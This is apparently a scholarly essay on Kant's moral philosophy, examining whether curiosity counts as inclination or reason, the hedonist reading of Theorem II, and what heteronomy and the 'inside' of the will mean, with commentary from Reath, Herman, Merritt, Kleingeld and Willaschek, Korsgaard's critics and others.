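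The recommender's praise is irrelevant, because none of the steward's good tastes protects you. His love of learning gives him a motive to take the money, since books and travel are expensive, and so does his pleasure in helping the needy. Only the risk of discovery restrains him, and he weighs it like any other disadvantage. If he avoids stealing from you only when it is unsafe, it makes no difference to you whether he would have spent the money on a library or on gambling.

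Just before this, Kant describes an acquaintance who tries to justify giving false testimony by appealing to a sacred duty to look after his own happiness, and then lists the advantages he gained. Kant says you would either laugh in his face or shrink back in disgust, but that you would have no objection to make if a man's principles may rest solely on his own advantage. The steward also acts for his own advantage, though his is more attractive.

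The story supports the claim that the quality of what a person enjoys does not show whether her principle could be a law. It does not prove the stronger claim that all pleasures are of one kind, because someone could think that the pleasure of learning differs deeply from the pleasure of gambling and still refuse to employ the steward. The weaker claim may be enough for Kant's moral purposes.

### Does Kant think people want only pleasure?

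Kant's talk of expected satisfaction has led many readers to think that, on his view, every motive except respect for the moral law aims at pleasure. According to Vazquez, most scholars read him this way. Griffiths (1991), in *Kant's Psychological Hedonism*, writes that Kant appears to be "a thoroughgoing psychological hedonist" about human beings considered as part of nature. Psychological hedonism is the view that people ultimately want only pleasure or the avoidance of pain. Iain Morrisson defends a version of this reading in a 2008 book, which Louden reviews in *Kant and the Role of Pleasure in Moral Action*, noting that the claim is controversial. The article *Kant's hedonism* interprets Kant as rejecting hedonism in moral matters but keeping it as a theory of what makes a human life happy, a position it calls "prudential hedonism".

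If Kant does hold psychological hedonism, Theorem II is hard to defend, because the view is implausible. T. H. Green, an Oxford philosopher whose views were otherwise close to Kant's, argued in *Prolegomena to Ethics* (1883) that the pleasure of satisfying a desire cannot be what one originally wanted, because that pleasure depends on already wanting something else. Terence Irwin, a historian of ethics, similarly objects that people want many things besides pleasure and that Kant gives no good reason to think otherwise.

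Ines's case supports Green and Irwin. Suppose a hypnotist offers to make her certain that the street bends round an old ford, whether or not there was one. She would be as delighted as if she had found the proof herself, never discover the trick, and save two years of Tuesday evenings. The hypnotist's offer is better than the archive on all four of Kant's measures. She would surely refuse it, because she wants to know why the street bends and the hypnotist can only make her feel as if she knew.

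In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argues that pleasure can be among the causes of a desire without being its object. When a person wants a glass of port, the thought of drinking it may please him now, and this pleasure may help to produce the desire. The object of his desire is still the port.

Kant's proof of Theorem II moves from the pleasure a person can feel now at the thought of a thing's existence to the agreeableness she expects from the thing later. But feeling the first pleasure does not imply expecting the second. The thought of an answer can excite Ines tonight without her aiming at any excitement she will feel when she finds it.

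Andrews Reath challenged the hedonist reading in a 1989 essay, *Hedonism, Heteronomy, and Kant's Principle of Happiness*. He reads Theorem II as a claim about how desires give people reasons, which does not require Kant to hold that all desires are for the same thing. According to a review of his collected essays, *Agency and Autonomy in Kant's Moral Theory, by Andrews Reath* (2010), he takes the principle of happiness to represent the structure that all non-moral choices share. This agrees with his reading of Theorem I. One person may want knowledge and another a hospital for her town, but their principles are alike because neither would hold without the interest behind it.

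Barbara Herman's *The Will and its Objects* examines the notion of pleasure itself, starting from *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where Kant attributes a faculty of desire to any being that can bring things about by representing them (6:211). Herman describes pleasure as a "toward-relation", an orientation of an active being to something it represents. When a hungry person smells new bread, the smell turns him toward the bread, and a desire arises. Sometimes the order is reversed, as when someone sees a person in need, recognises that she ought to help, and is turned toward helping by that recognition. Herman denies that Kant confuses the pleasure that can be the goal of an action with the pleasure that accompanies an activity. On her account, Kant can hold that pleasure is present wherever there is desire without holding that anyone is therefore seeking pleasure.

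Herman's account makes Kant's theory more believable, but it does not fit everything in the first remark. An orientation toward an object can be stronger or weaker, but it makes little sense to ask how easily someone can obtain it or how often she can repeat it, whereas these are natural questions about enjoyment. Kant also says explicitly that the man with the book thinks about the agreeableness he expects. Kant may be describing one sort of chooser, "the man who cares only for the enjoyment of life", and not everyone who acts on a desire. But the remark does not draw that distinction clearly, and the hedonist reading has a real basis in the text.

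### Theorem II without hedonism

One version of Theorem II does not depend on hedonism. If a person adopts a principle because she desires something, the principle gives her a reason to act only because she is constituted to care about that thing. When two such principles conflict, she can choose between them only by asking which better suits the life she wants. These principles are of one kind because they share this dependence, however different their objects are.

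Pendlebury's account of happiness supports this version. Kant usually defines happiness in terms of the satisfaction of inclinations, with the requirement that a person's aims fit together over her whole life. On this definition, any maxim based on inclination comes under happiness, whatever the inclination is for. Pendlebury admits that Kant also connects happiness with pleasure, which is why Lewis White Beck could call happiness "a systematic whole of pleasures", but replies that this does not commit Kant to the view that our inclinations are for pleasure.

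Pendlebury's account makes a substantive claim, even though defining happiness as getting what one's inclinations are for may seem to make Theorem II true by definition. The claim is that inclinations carry weight in deliberation only because every finite rational being has its own happiness as an end, and each inclination is a candidate for inclusion in that end. Ines need not think about her happiness while she reads a deed. But if she asks whether to spend another winter on the street, and has only her inclinations to go on, she has to ask how much it matters to her compared with the other things she wants.

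This version applies to curiosity without treating it as a desire for pleasant feelings. Ines wants the truth about the street and would refuse the hypnotist, but her principle is still material because it rests on her wanting that truth. The steward is still no safer to employ if he loves knowledge itself. If he wants a particular manuscript, he may not stop until he has it, whereas he might settle for an easier pleasure if he wanted only the enjoyment of learning.

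Kant does have to give up the claims that the pleasures of reading and hunting differ only in degree and that the four measures could settle every choice between them. His attack on the refined pleasures also loses some of its force. The comparison with supersubtle matter works against someone who thinks that pleasure becomes a higher motive by becoming finer, but not against someone who says that pleasure was never her motive. Kant has to tell her that a desire for knowledge itself is as much a part of her particular constitution as a liking for cards.

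Green would not accept that answer for every case. He and other British idealists thought that a person's good consists in developing distinctively human capacities, whether or not she is inclined to develop them. Someone who studies for that reason is not basing her choice on her inclinations, so the surviving version of Theorem II does not apply to her as it stands. Irwin makes the corresponding point about the ancients. According to Vazquez, Irwin concludes that most of them, above all the Stoics, meet Kant's own requirements for an adequate moral theory, although their theories begin from happiness.

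To count such people as acting from self-love, Kant would have to show that the goodness of developed capacities can move someone only through an inclination toward it. Theorem II assumes this, because it concerns principles that already rest on a desired object. Kant can argue for it with the challenge he and Reath put to Wolff, that an ideal of perfection gives a reason only to those who take an interest in it, unless a prior law requires everyone to pursue it. If that challenge fails, a principle of developing one's mind could bind people without being a principle of self-love or the moral law. Ines's case would not change, because she goes to the archive out of a desire to know about the street.

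## Whether curiosity belongs to reason or to inclination

So far this report has treated Ines's curiosity as an inclination. If reason instead demands it of anyone who can reason, neither Theorem I nor Theorem II obviously covers it. Several passages in Kant support this view, and some are hard to reconcile with the first chapter of the second *Critique*.

### The interest of speculative reason

Late in that book, Kant attributes to every faculty of the mind an interest, meaning a principle that states the condition under which the faculty comes into use (5:119–120). He says that reason determines the interests of all the faculties, including its own. In its speculative use, which aims to know what is the case, reason's interest is knowledge of the object "pushed to the highest a priori principles", which are principles that do not depend on experience. In its practical use, its interest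 is to determine the will with respect to its final and complete end.

Kant adds that this interest is only in extending reason, not in avoiding contradiction, because consistency is a condition of having reason at all. A person with a few consistent beliefs who wanted no more would therefore be neglecting this interest. Suppose Ines finds a deed showing that the street bends round an old ford. That answers her question, but she may go on to ask why streets keep their course after a river has moved, and whether one principle explains this in other towns too. Kant does not mention enjoyment when he describes the interest. Ines asks because something is still unexplained, and any being that used reason to know things would have the same ground for asking.

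This is the best passage for a defender of curiosity. On Reath's reading, Theorem I does not cover an interest that is essential to rational capacity, and here Kant seems to name one. He also separates this interest from inclination. In the same pages he asks whether speculative reason must accept propositions it cannot prove, such as the existence of God, if practical reason needs them. He answers that it would not have to if practical reason merely managed people's inclinations, since each person's taste would then fill speculative reason with fantasies (5:120–121).

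But "interest" has two meanings here. In the *Groundwork*, an interest is something a person takes in an action or an object, and it can move her to act (4:413). The interest of a faculty is the principle of its proper exercise. Similarly, the aim of chess is checkmate, and someone who doesn't try for it is hardly playing, but that aim gives nobody a reason to start a game this evening. The defender can reply that people can't opt out of reasoning as they can opt out of chess. That is true of reasoning in general, but Ines can leave the ford alone without becoming any less rational.

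Kant also says that "all interest is ultimately practical" (5:121). He is deciding which use of reason takes precedence when the speculative and practical uses are combined, and he chooses the practical because the interest of speculative reason "is conditional" and becomes complete only in practice. He does not mean that people want knowledge only for its uses, as the line might suggest out of context. His view does not make the wish to know an inclination, but it does mean that the interest in knowledge cannot be the final basis for deciding what anyone should do.

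### Pleasure before desire and pleasure after it

In the introduction to *The Metaphysics of Morals* (6:212–213, translated by Thomas Abbott in *Kant's Critique of Practical Reason and Other Works*), Kant sorts pleasures by their relation to desire. If the pleasure causes the desire, the desire is an appetite, and a habitual appetite is an inclination. If something else determines the desire and the pleasure can only follow, the pleasure is intellectual, and the person has an interest of reason in the object. That interest may produce a habitual desire, which Kant allows us to call an inclination too, "in order to accommodate ourselves to common speech". He names it a *sense-free inclination* and insists that it is the effect of the interest of reason, not its cause.

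Kant gives no example of a sense-free inclination and does not mention knowledge at this point. He requires that the interest rest on pure principles of reason alone. In an introduction to morals, the obvious case is someone who has done what is right for so long, because it is right, that she now habitually wants to. A scholar's settled love of truth also looks like a natural example, but to include it the defender needs a pure principle that determines a person's will to seek knowledge. The duty to develop one's talents is one such principle, so a person who took up study from duty and now wants to study every day may well have a sense-free inclination. The interest of speculative reason would be another only if it could move the will by itself, which is the point in dispute.

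Two pages later, Kant groups the desire for knowledge with the natural impulses instead (6:215). He argues that only experience can teach us what gives us pleasure, and that we learn it through the impulses towards food, sex, rest and movement and, "in the development of our natural capacities", the desires for honour and for knowledge. He says that these teach each individual "in his own special way". So a person learns by experience that knowledge pleases her, and another person may learn something different. Kant gave these two reasons in Theorem I for denying that a desire can supply a law.

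Merritt, in *Kant on the Pleasures of Understanding*, reads the list more favourably to curiosity. She takes Kant to group honour and knowledge separately because these drives, unlike hunger, can express our rational nature, though only once people have cultivated them. She connects this with his distinction between an animal endowed with the capacity for reason and a rational animal that has made itself what it ought to be (7:321). She infers that cultivation changes the character of the drive, because Kant thinks enlightenment consists in the readiness to use one's own cognitive powers well, not in acquiring information.

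The inference is reasonable, but it gives less support than it seems to for the claim that curiosity belongs to reason, because Kant presents this cultivation as a duty (6:387). On that account, the cultivated wish to know gets its authority from the duty, while the uncultivated wish remains an inclination, like hunger.

In a private note from the mid-1760s, Kant also called himself a researcher by inclination. He had once believed that the pursuit of knowledge alone could be the honour of humanity, and had despised people who knew nothing, until Rousseau set him right. He wrote this some twenty years before the *Groundwork*, when "inclination" was not yet a technical term for him, so the note cannot settle whether curiosity belongs to reason or to inclination. But it fits the list of impulses better than the sense-free inclination.

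### Discovered order and novelty

In the introduction to his *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant says that attaining any aim brings pleasure (5:187). Discovering that several unlike laws of nature fall under one principle is, he writes, "the ground of a very noticeable pleasure, often indeed admiration". Newton's readers could feel it when one law covered both a falling stone and the moon's orbit. Merritt explains that this pleasure belongs to comprehension, which means seeing how separate pieces of knowledge fit into a larger whole. It is therefore rare, since ordinary perception fulfils no deliberate aim and most small successes in an inquiry only lead to the next step.

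Kant thinks people no longer notice any pleasure in nature's division into genera and species. That pleasure "must certainly have been there in its time", but it has gradually merged with ordinary knowledge.

The passage helps the defender because the pleasure comes after the aim. Kant adds that the aim depends on an a priori principle, that nature is orderly enough for us to understand. The pleasure therefore also has an a priori ground, valid for everyone. This seems to contradict the premise of Theorem I that nobody can tell before experience what will please. Kant avoids the contradiction by adding that he means only how the object suits our power to know it, without reference to the faculty of desire. It follows that everyone has a ground for being pleased by order when they find it, but not that anyone has a ground for looking for it.

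A person who has felt this pleasure may still go looking for it. Suppose Ines discovers that the bend in a street and a row of damp cellars have the same explanation, and is delighted. She was looking for the explanation, and the delight followed when she found it. A week later she goes out hoping to feel that delight again. The expected pleasure now motivates her search, so Theorem II applies to her principle, even though Kant traced this same pleasure to an a priori ground. Because the pleasure fades as the order becomes familiar, she needs a new puzzle, much as an artificial agent rewarded for learning progress has to leave an activity it has mastered.

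Kant says that inclinations in general grow with indulgence and leave "a still greater void than we had thought to fill" (5:118). This closely fits Ines, but it is weak evidence that her curiosity is an inclination, because reason's search for explanations has no natural stopping point either. For each principle, we can ask what explains it.

In section 25 of his *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), Kant lists novelty with contrast and change among the things that make sense impressions more vivid. Things that are new, rare or hidden enliven attention, which familiarity deadens. He then defines curiosity narrowly, as the propensity to acquire a piece of knowledge merely because it has one of these qualities. He calls it an inclination and faults it only when people pry into what properly concerns only others.

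The pleasures of novelty and of discovered order both wear off, but for different reasons. An antiquary's excitement at a coin from an ancient kingdom does not depend on his having understood anything, and when it passes he may know no more than he did. The pleasure of discovered order passes because the order has become part of how the person knows things. Someone who drops a question as soon as it stops being new is curious in the narrow sense of the *Anthropology*. Ines probably does this with some questions and stays with others through a dull stretch until the pieces fit, which means wanting something that novelty cannot supply.

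### Pleasure without interest

Kant describes one pleasure that seems to involve no inclination, the pleasure of finding something beautiful. If someone asks a visitor whether a palace is beautiful, he does not answer the question by saying that he would not want to live there, or that the money should have gone elsewhere (5:204–205). The question is whether merely contemplating the palace pleases him, however little he cares whether it exists. Kant calls this pleasure disinterested. He says we linger over a beautiful thing because our contemplation of it strengthens and renews itself without any further aim (5:222). When we linger because some attractive feature keeps catching our attention, by contrast, the mind is passive.

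Ines could be studying a map at eleven at night, following the pattern of the lanes and wanting nothing from it. Kant describes something similar in the second *Critique*, where he says that people come to like whatever makes them feel that they are extending their powers of knowledge. He recalls that Leibniz, after examining an insect under a microscope, put it back on its leaf because he had learned from it and felt that it had done him a kindness (5:160).

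A judgement of beauty adds nothing to what a person knows. Merritt concludes that the pleasure of taste can neither satisfy nor frustrate the desire to know, and notes that a botanist must set aside what he knows about a flower's function to enjoy its beauty (5:229). She still believes that this pleasure engages a general desire to understand the world. To show that taste does not require a person to stop wanting things, she describes a radio interview with a man whose body produced no testosterone for four months. He lost all desire, and everything he saw, including weeds and the bolts in hubcaps, struck him as beautiful, but in the flattest way possible. Merritt says that the man was ill, and that taste in a healthy person is a way of finding things interesting.

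On Merritt's account, which is partly a reconstruction and not strictly Kant's own statement, the desire to know makes the enjoyment of beauty possible for us. This is plausible, but a defender who accepts it can no longer use beauty as an example of curiosity without desire.

Kant gives the pleasure of extending one's powers a limited role. He brings up Leibniz while discussing pupils who enjoy judging moral cases because it exercises their minds. He says such pupils admire virtue without seeking it, since they remain indifferent to whether its object exists. This kind of pleasure may explain why Ines stays at the map once she is looking at it, but not why she goes to the archive to consult another, because by then she wants something to happen. A lack of interest in the object also doesn't prove that a motive is higher than inclination. In the *Anthropology* Kant says that the curiosity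 he describes merely plays with ideas and has no other interest in its object, but he calls it an inclination.

### Whether to inquire tonight

Suppose a chemist, Tomas, suspects that two laws he has always taught separately follow from a single one. A series of measurements will settle the question by eight this evening, but he has promised to drive a colleague to the station at six. If he follows reason's interest in knowledge, he will prefer one law to two, look for an explanation of any exception, and keep the reading that does not fit his curve. None of this bears on what he should do at six. Kant holds that others can compel us to keep a promise, and he does not class promise-keeping with acts of benevolence (6:220). If Tomas stays in the laboratory, something other than the standard of good inquiry has decided the matter, most likely the satisfaction he expects from seeing the result.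 In that case, his principle falls under Theorem II.

The promise is weak evidence, since duties of benevolence also give way to promises and are still duties. A free evening, when Tomas could measure, practise the cello or go to bed, is a better test. The standard of good inquiry doesn't settle which he should do, because he would meet it just as well by measuring carefully on Thursday. If he measures tonight, he must have some other reason, and if he has only his likings to consult, Kant's account of self-love describes him correctly.

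The defender should answer by describing a different Tomas, who has worked on the problem through two dull years. If a rival solved it first, he would be glad and would read the paper that night. He is moved by the fact that two laws stand side by side without an explanation, and he thinks this gives anyone who could help explain it a reason to try. Any pleasure comes afterwards. Kant says that it is "one and the same reason" that judges by a priori principles in theory and in practice (5:121), so the defender can ask why a demand of that reason should be alien to the will. If the description is accurate, Tomas has something close to a sense-free inclination, and Theorem II does not apply to him even with its hedonism removed, because his motive does not depend on any peculiarity of his constitution.

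Kant could grant all of this and still call the principle heteronomous. He applies the term to ideals of reason as well as to inclinations (4:444), and a completed system of knowledge is such an ideal. If Tomas adopts the maxim "I pursue whatever brings our knowledge nearer to a system" because the system is worth having, he is more like Wolff, with his ideal of perfection, than like the man who gives up a book for a hunt.

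This seems the better reading of Kant, though it concedes to the defender that there may be a wish to know that is not an inclination. Such a wish still cannot serve as a practical law, because the interest of speculative reason determines what counts as knowing something well, but not whether a person should be trying to know it now. To be autonomous, Tomas's principle would have to be grounded in the will's own lawgiving. The duty to develop his powers would provide that ground, with the promise limiting how he carries it out, and his liking for chemistry may reasonably guide the choices the duty leaves open.

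It is hard to say how many scientists resemble the second Tomas. Kant doubted that anyone could rule out a secret impulse of self-love, even behind an act that seemed to come purely from duty (4:407). The same doubt applies to a chemist who says he would have been just as glad if his rival had made the discovery first.

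## What counts as inside and outside the will

Tomas, the chemist who wants to explain two laws by one, may be moved by something that belongs to reason, and nobody else imposes it on him. On Kant's view, his principle is still heteronomous if he holds it because the completed system is worth having. People often take heteronomy to mean rule from outside, but Tomas's principle is plainly not outside Tomas, so we can ask what it is outside of.

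### Six principles, three of them internal

After stating Theorem IV, Kant classifies all the material principles on which philosophers had tried to found morality (5:40). He calls a principle subjective if people can know its ground only by experience, and objective if its ground is a concept of reason. He then divides each group into external and internal principles.

| | External | Internal |
|---|---|---|
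| **Subjective** | Education (Montaigne); the civil constitution (Mandeville) | Physical feeling (Epicurus); moral feeling (Hutcheson) |
| **Objective** | The will of God (Crusius and other theological moralists) | Perfection (Wolff and the Stoics) |

Michel de Montaigne argued that what people call conscience comes from the customs they grow up with. Bernard Mandeville thought lawmakers had made people public-spirited by flattering them. Christian August Crusius derived duty from God's will. Francis Hutcheson held that people approve of kindness through a moral sense, much as they see colours through their eyes.

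Kant does not define "internal", but he puts perfection in the internal column because it is a quality of the human being. God is a separate being and therefore external. "Internal" thus has its ordinary meaning of belonging to the person, and Ines's curiosity is internal in this sense. It probably belongs with physical feeling, under Epicurus, since Kant credits him with tracing many pleasures to the use of the higher cognitive powers. Her curiosity would still be internal even if a schoolteacher inspired it. Education would be her ground only if she studied streets because she had learned that one should.

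All six principles are heteronomous, including the three internal ones, and Kant does not think the internal principles are better as a group. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysics of Morals*, the older translation of the *Groundwork*, he ranks the four that do not depend on human institutions (4:442–443), and both the worst and the best are internal. He considers private happiness the most objectionable because anyone who relies on it puts the motives to virtue and to vice in the same class and learns only to calculate better. He thinks more highly of moral feeling, though he classes it under happiness because it too rests on agreeableness. He prefers perfection to both moral feeling and the will of God.

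Kant claims that the table covers every possible case except his own formal principle. He leaves that principle out, even though reason is as internal to people as perfection is, because the table contains only principles grounded in an object. The four boxes do cover every material principle, since each must be empirical or rational, and internal or external. But they could also hold principles other than the six Kant names. W. D. Ross's moral truths, which hold whatever anyone wants or commands, would be rational and external without being anyone's will.

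### Why perfection fails

The principle of perfection comes closest to what Kant is looking for. Wolff taught that people ought to do whatever makes them and their condition more perfect. Reason supplies the concept of perfection, and the principle does not appeal to pleasure or to another person's command. It would qualify as autonomous if being rational and coming from inside the person were enough.

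Kant replies by asking what perfection means in the practical sense (5:41). He sets aside the theoretical sense, which is a thing's completeness in its own kind. Practical perfection is a thing's fitness for all sorts of purposes, which in a human being means talent and the skill that strengthens it. Because fitness is always for some purpose, a person must have ends before her own perfection can give her a reason to act. An end that must precede the rule is the matter of the will, and Kant holds that such an end is always empirical. He concludes that people who improve their talents on this basis do so for the advantages they expect in life, which reduces Wolff's principle to Epicurus's.

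Ines's skill with old handwriting equips her equally well to date a deed or to forge one. Kant makes the same point in the *Groundwork* about the physician and the poisoner, whose instructions are equally good as means to their ends (4:415). He adds that parents have their children learn many things because nobody yet knows what ends the children will have, but that parents often neglect to teach them to judge the worth of those ends.

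The weak point is the premise that an end that comes before the rule is always empirical. Wolff could reply that he meant the fulfilment of human nature, not skill, and that reason can recognise this fulfilment as worth pursuing for its own sake. To deny that such an end exists because all prior ends are empirical is to assume what Wolff disputes.

Kant has a better reply in the *Groundwork*, where he says that the concept of perfection is empty and indefinite, and that anyone who tries to specify which perfection people ought to seek must tacitly presuppose the morality he set out to explain (4:443). If Wolff says that honesty perfects a person and cunning does not, he is already relying on a moral view about honesty. This reply works against a general ideal of human perfection. It works less well against Tomas, whose ideal is quite definite, since he can say which results would bring chemistry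 nearer to a single system.

In Tomas's case, Kant has to rely on the passage about heteronomy through reason (4:444). An ideal can influence a person's will only because of what the person is like, which for Kant includes "the understanding and reason" as well as inclination and taste. People by nature take satisfaction in using these faculties too. So Kant counts even the satisfaction of applying one's mind to a worthy object as something that nature contributes and that people discover by experience. For the ideal to be binding, Tomas would need a further law by which he necessarily wills it. The duty to develop one's powers is such a law, and it makes perfection something to aim at but not the ground of the obligation.

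### A foreign impulse in one's own nature

The impulse that Kant calls alien, or "foreign" in the older translation, gives the will its law through the subject's own nature, which is *gestimmt*, or tuned, to be receptive to it (4:444), as one string sounds when someone plucks another of the same pitch. The deeds in the archive attract Ines only because she is the sort of person who responds to them, and she would have nothing to respond to without the deeds, or at least the thought of them.

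"Foreign" has to mean foreign to the will, not outside the person, because Kant applies the same account to perfection, which is a quality of the person. According to *Kant's Legacy* in The Philosophers' Magazine, Kant defines a free will as independent of "alien causes," which include mere inclinations.

Near the end of the *Groundwork* (4:457–458), Kant identifies a person's proper self with his will. A person can think of himself as part of the world of sense, with needs and impulses, and also as an intelligence with a will. When he thinks of himself in the second way, Kant holds, he does not hold himself responsible for his inclinations or ascribe them to his proper self. But he does ascribe to his will any indulgence he shows them at the expense of reason's laws.

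This is plausible as a claim about responsibility. A dog's owner is not to blame when it barks at the postman, but she is to blame if she leaves the gate open. Similarly, Ines did not decide that old deeds would excite her, but she did decide to spend her Tuesdays on them. She may also have to answer for her taste for local history, since she worked to acquire it, but she would be answering for the work she chose to do rather than for the taste itself.

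Kant's case against heteronomy does not depend on the stronger claim that Ines's curiosity is not really part of who she is, though the words "proper self" suggest it. Her friends would reject that claim, since her curiosity is one of the first things they would mention about her. Ines could accept Theorem I and still regard her curiosity as her most characteristic trait.

Kant's argument requires that the desire lie outside reason's own lawgiving. The desire may still be inside the person in every ordinary sense, as part of her body, history and character. Whether an inner state can drive her mechanically is a separate question about freedom, since a desire can lie outside reason's lawgiving without driving her.

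### What is left inside

Kant identifies the will with practical reason (4:412), so only what belongs to practical reason is inside the will. A modern reader may take this to mean the laws each person makes for herself. On that view, morality is inside Ines's will because she makes its laws, while her curiosity is outside because she did not make it.

Most commentators think that Kant regards the Moral Law, the supreme principle of morality, as self-legislated, at least in some figurative sense. Kleingeld and Willaschek (2019) reject this view in *Autonomy Without Paradox*, where they distinguish the Moral Law from the many particular moral laws, such as the law against lying. The view they reject leads to a difficulty that critics call the Kantian paradox. If Ines's own act made the Moral Law binding, it seems that she could release herself by a second act on Friday evening, when she would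 like to keep the collector's map. If she had a good reason for the first act, that reason was binding before she legislated anything.

Some commentators reply that nobody chooses the law's content, and a person gives it only its obligatory force. Kant does distinguish the author of a law from the author of the obligation to obey it (6:227). Kleingeld and Willaschek think this concession does not go far enough, because the law's force would still depend on something the will does. They argue that, for Kant, people author neither the content nor the force of the Moral Law. On their reading, it is a basic principle of practical reason that rests on nothing deeper, and people come to acknowledge it when they deliberate. It is therefore neither self-imposed nor imposed by anyone else.

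Part of their evidence is Kant's wording. By their count, Kant uses "autonomy" 25 times in the *Groundwork* but never uses the noun "self-legislation". The adjective "self-legislating" appears once, in a sentence about how we must *view* the will (4:431). In the second *Critique* he writes that pure reason gives the human being a universal law (5:31), and they point out that the giver and the receiver here are different. They concede that some passages can be read the usual way, but argue that none has to be, and that their own reading fits the context more naturally and makes better philosophical sense.

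On their account, self-legislation has a limited role as a thought experiment for testing maxims. Ines can regard her duty to return the collector's map as her own legislation, since it comes from a test that her reason applies. But she did not invent the test and could not have changed its result.

This makes the inside of the will surprisingly impersonal. The collector's reason contains the same principle as hers, which is why Kant's self-governing persons all arrive at the same law. Her curiosity about the bend in the street is outside her will, even though it distinguishes her from almost everyone else in town. If "inside" meant whatever is most one's own, her curiosity would be inside and the shared principle outside.

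Someone may ask why a principle Ines did not write is any less foreign to her than a desire she did not choose. Kleingeld and Willaschek answer that a principle of practical reason is a principle of her own will, so the laws that follow from it are not imposed on her. This is a good answer for anyone who already identifies the will with practical reason, but it has less force for someone who thinks the will also includes lasting loves.

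In *Self-Legislation and the Apriority of the Moral Law*, a reply to two commentators, Kleingeld denies that Kant makes the Moral Law a condition of all practical reasoning. On her reading, a being without the Moral Law could still weigh reasons and act on them, but its actions could not be morally good or evil.

Kant asks which principles could be laws, and he calls foreign whatever fails that test when someone treats it as a law. A desire treated as a law counts as outside the will because it fails the test, so it seems a mistake to use the boundary of the will as an independent argument against desire-based principles.

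### Whether desires become alien

Many philosophers who admire Kant still object to how he describes desire. They often target an image from Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), in which she finds in herself a strong impulse to act. She writes, "I back up and bring that impulse into view". Once she has this distance, the impulse no longer dominates her, and she can ask whether it gives her a reason.

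Pendlebury discusses several critics of the image, among them Kyla Ebels-Duggan, Matthew Boyle and Richard Moran. They object that it turns a person's desires into brute events that happen to her, like hiccups, which is not how wanting feels. When Ines wonders about the street, she is attending to the street, not to a push inside her. The image also faces what Boyle calls an "interaction problem". If a desire, like a hiccup, has nothing to do with reason, it is mysterious how it could give a rational person even a provisional reason to act. Several of the critics add that Korsgaard probably did not mean the image this way.

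The critics say instead that a rational being's desires are themselves exercises of reason. On this view, which Pendlebury calls transformativism, Ines's wish to know is something like a judgement that the street is worth understanding, with feeling added.

Pendlebury accepts that Kant's inclinations originate outside reason but denies that this creates a problem. On his view, reason gives them importance through the end of happiness. To show that this is a substantive view, he imagines a being for whom it is false. The being has moral reason and animal instincts, and its reason intervenes only when instinct would lead it to do something wrong. It eats when instinct moves it to eat, unless, say, the food belongs to someone else. Its desires would have no importance for its reason. Kant says that human reason, by contrast, has a commission from our sensible nature, which it cannot refuse,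 to look after our interests and to make maxims with a view to happiness (5:61).

Pendlebury traces the commission to need. Human beings, like other animals, stay alive because their inclinations direct them to what they need. A rational animal also knows that its life extends into the future, so it has to fit its wants together. Reason in such a being is partly constituted by this task. He doubts that Korsgaard can say the same, because she rejects the idea of a necessary end, which she thinks would make the will unfree. He finds a possible solution for her in *Fellow Creatures* (2018), where she says that our inclinations direct us towards what is good for us. But she would have to add that securing one's own good is part of what a will is for.

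This answers Boyle's problem convincingly. Ines has a reason to go to the archive because knowing about the street is part of the life she wants, and reason is already committed to that life. It answers the complaint about alienation less completely, because a desire that reason is obliged to consider may still be alien to it.

Kant judges inclinations differently in different works. In the *Groundwork* he says that every rational being must wish to be entirely free of them (4:428), which is a strange wish when the inclination is something harmless, such as a love of old maps. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) he says that natural inclinations, considered in themselves, are good, and that trying to root them out would be futile, harmful and blameworthy (6:58). The later remark fits his theory better, because Theorems I to IV require only that nobody treat a desire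 as the source of a duty, and people can meet that requirement while regarding their desires as their own.

### Whether an inclination already involves reason

Tamar Schapiro, who coined the label "brute force" for the view that the critics reject, rejects it too. She argues that people act *on* their desires, whereas they merely respond to a fact such as the rain. In *The Nature of Inclination* (2009) and later work, she compares the part of a person that is inclined to an animal guided by instinct, rather than treating desires as judgements. When Ines feels drawn to the archive, this part of her is already active and sees the archive as the place to go. Her will then has to decide what to do about a motive that is hers but not rational.

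Eric Entrican Wilson replied in *Habitual Desire* (2016) that Schapiro's view is not Kant's. He argues that Kant's inclinations are settled dispositions, whereas Schapiro describes passing episodes of wanting. He also denies that Kant traces inclinations directly to a non-rational source, and thinks Schapiro separates the rational and non-rational parts of the soul much more sharply than Kant does.

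Kant's *Religion* offers textual support for Wilson. Kant says there that the kind of self-love that makes people compare their happiness with that of others requires reason (6:27), and rivalry and the wish for esteem grow from it. Walschots (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about love in *The Rationality of Love*. Kant calls love a matter of feeling, not willing (6:401), and distinguishes love as an inclination from beneficence done from duty (4:399), but Walschots argues that love as Kant understands it still involves the lover's rational capacities.

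Curiosity like Ines's also seems to support Wilson's view. A cat will investigate a new box, but to wonder why a street bends, Ines needs the idea of a cause and the thought that the street might have run straight. No merely instinctive part of her could supply these. Schapiro might answer that instinct attracts us to the unfamiliar and reason leads us to ask about it. That may be a fair account of how a child's curiosity develops, but in the adult Ines the attraction and the questioning are hard to separate.

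Pendlebury takes a position between the two. He thinks inclinations have a different role in a rational animal, where they act as proposals to a will, but are no more rational in themselves than those of other animals. This accounts for how people decide about their wants, but accounts less well for wants that nobody could have without concepts.

Whoever is right, reason's involvement in forming a desire does not make the desire's object a law. For Kant, the source of the idea behind a desire makes no difference (5:22–23). The dispute does affect how apt the word "foreign" is. If Wilson is right, Ines's reason has been involved in her curiosity from the start, and the desire is foreign only when considered as a possible source of law.

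### Love of God

The will of God is in the external column, and Kant argues that an ethics based on it faces a dilemma (4:443). Human beings have no direct insight into God's perfection. If they derive it from their own concepts, above all the concept of morality, they argue in a circle. If they leave morality out, they can conceive of God only as a being who desires glory and dominion and has the power to take revenge. People would then obey out of hope or fear. Kant says that God's will can move them only through the happiness they expect from it, unless an independent practical principle comes first (5:41).

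Ebels-Duggan (2018), in *Love (of God) as a Middle Way Between Dogmatism and Hyper-Rationalism*, thinks the dilemma leaves out believers who act from love. She traces the omission to Kant's idea of autonomy. On her reading, a person holds a principle autonomously only if she could defend it by argument against every intelligible doubt. Someone who lives by a code of honour can always be asked why honour matters, and he must either appeal to a deeper principle or insist on his own without further argument. The categorical imperative avoids this problem because asking whether a principle is fit to be a law already applies it. Ebels-Duggan calls this standard hyper-rationalism. She believes Kant is drawn to it because the only alternative he sees is accepting a principle without any reason.

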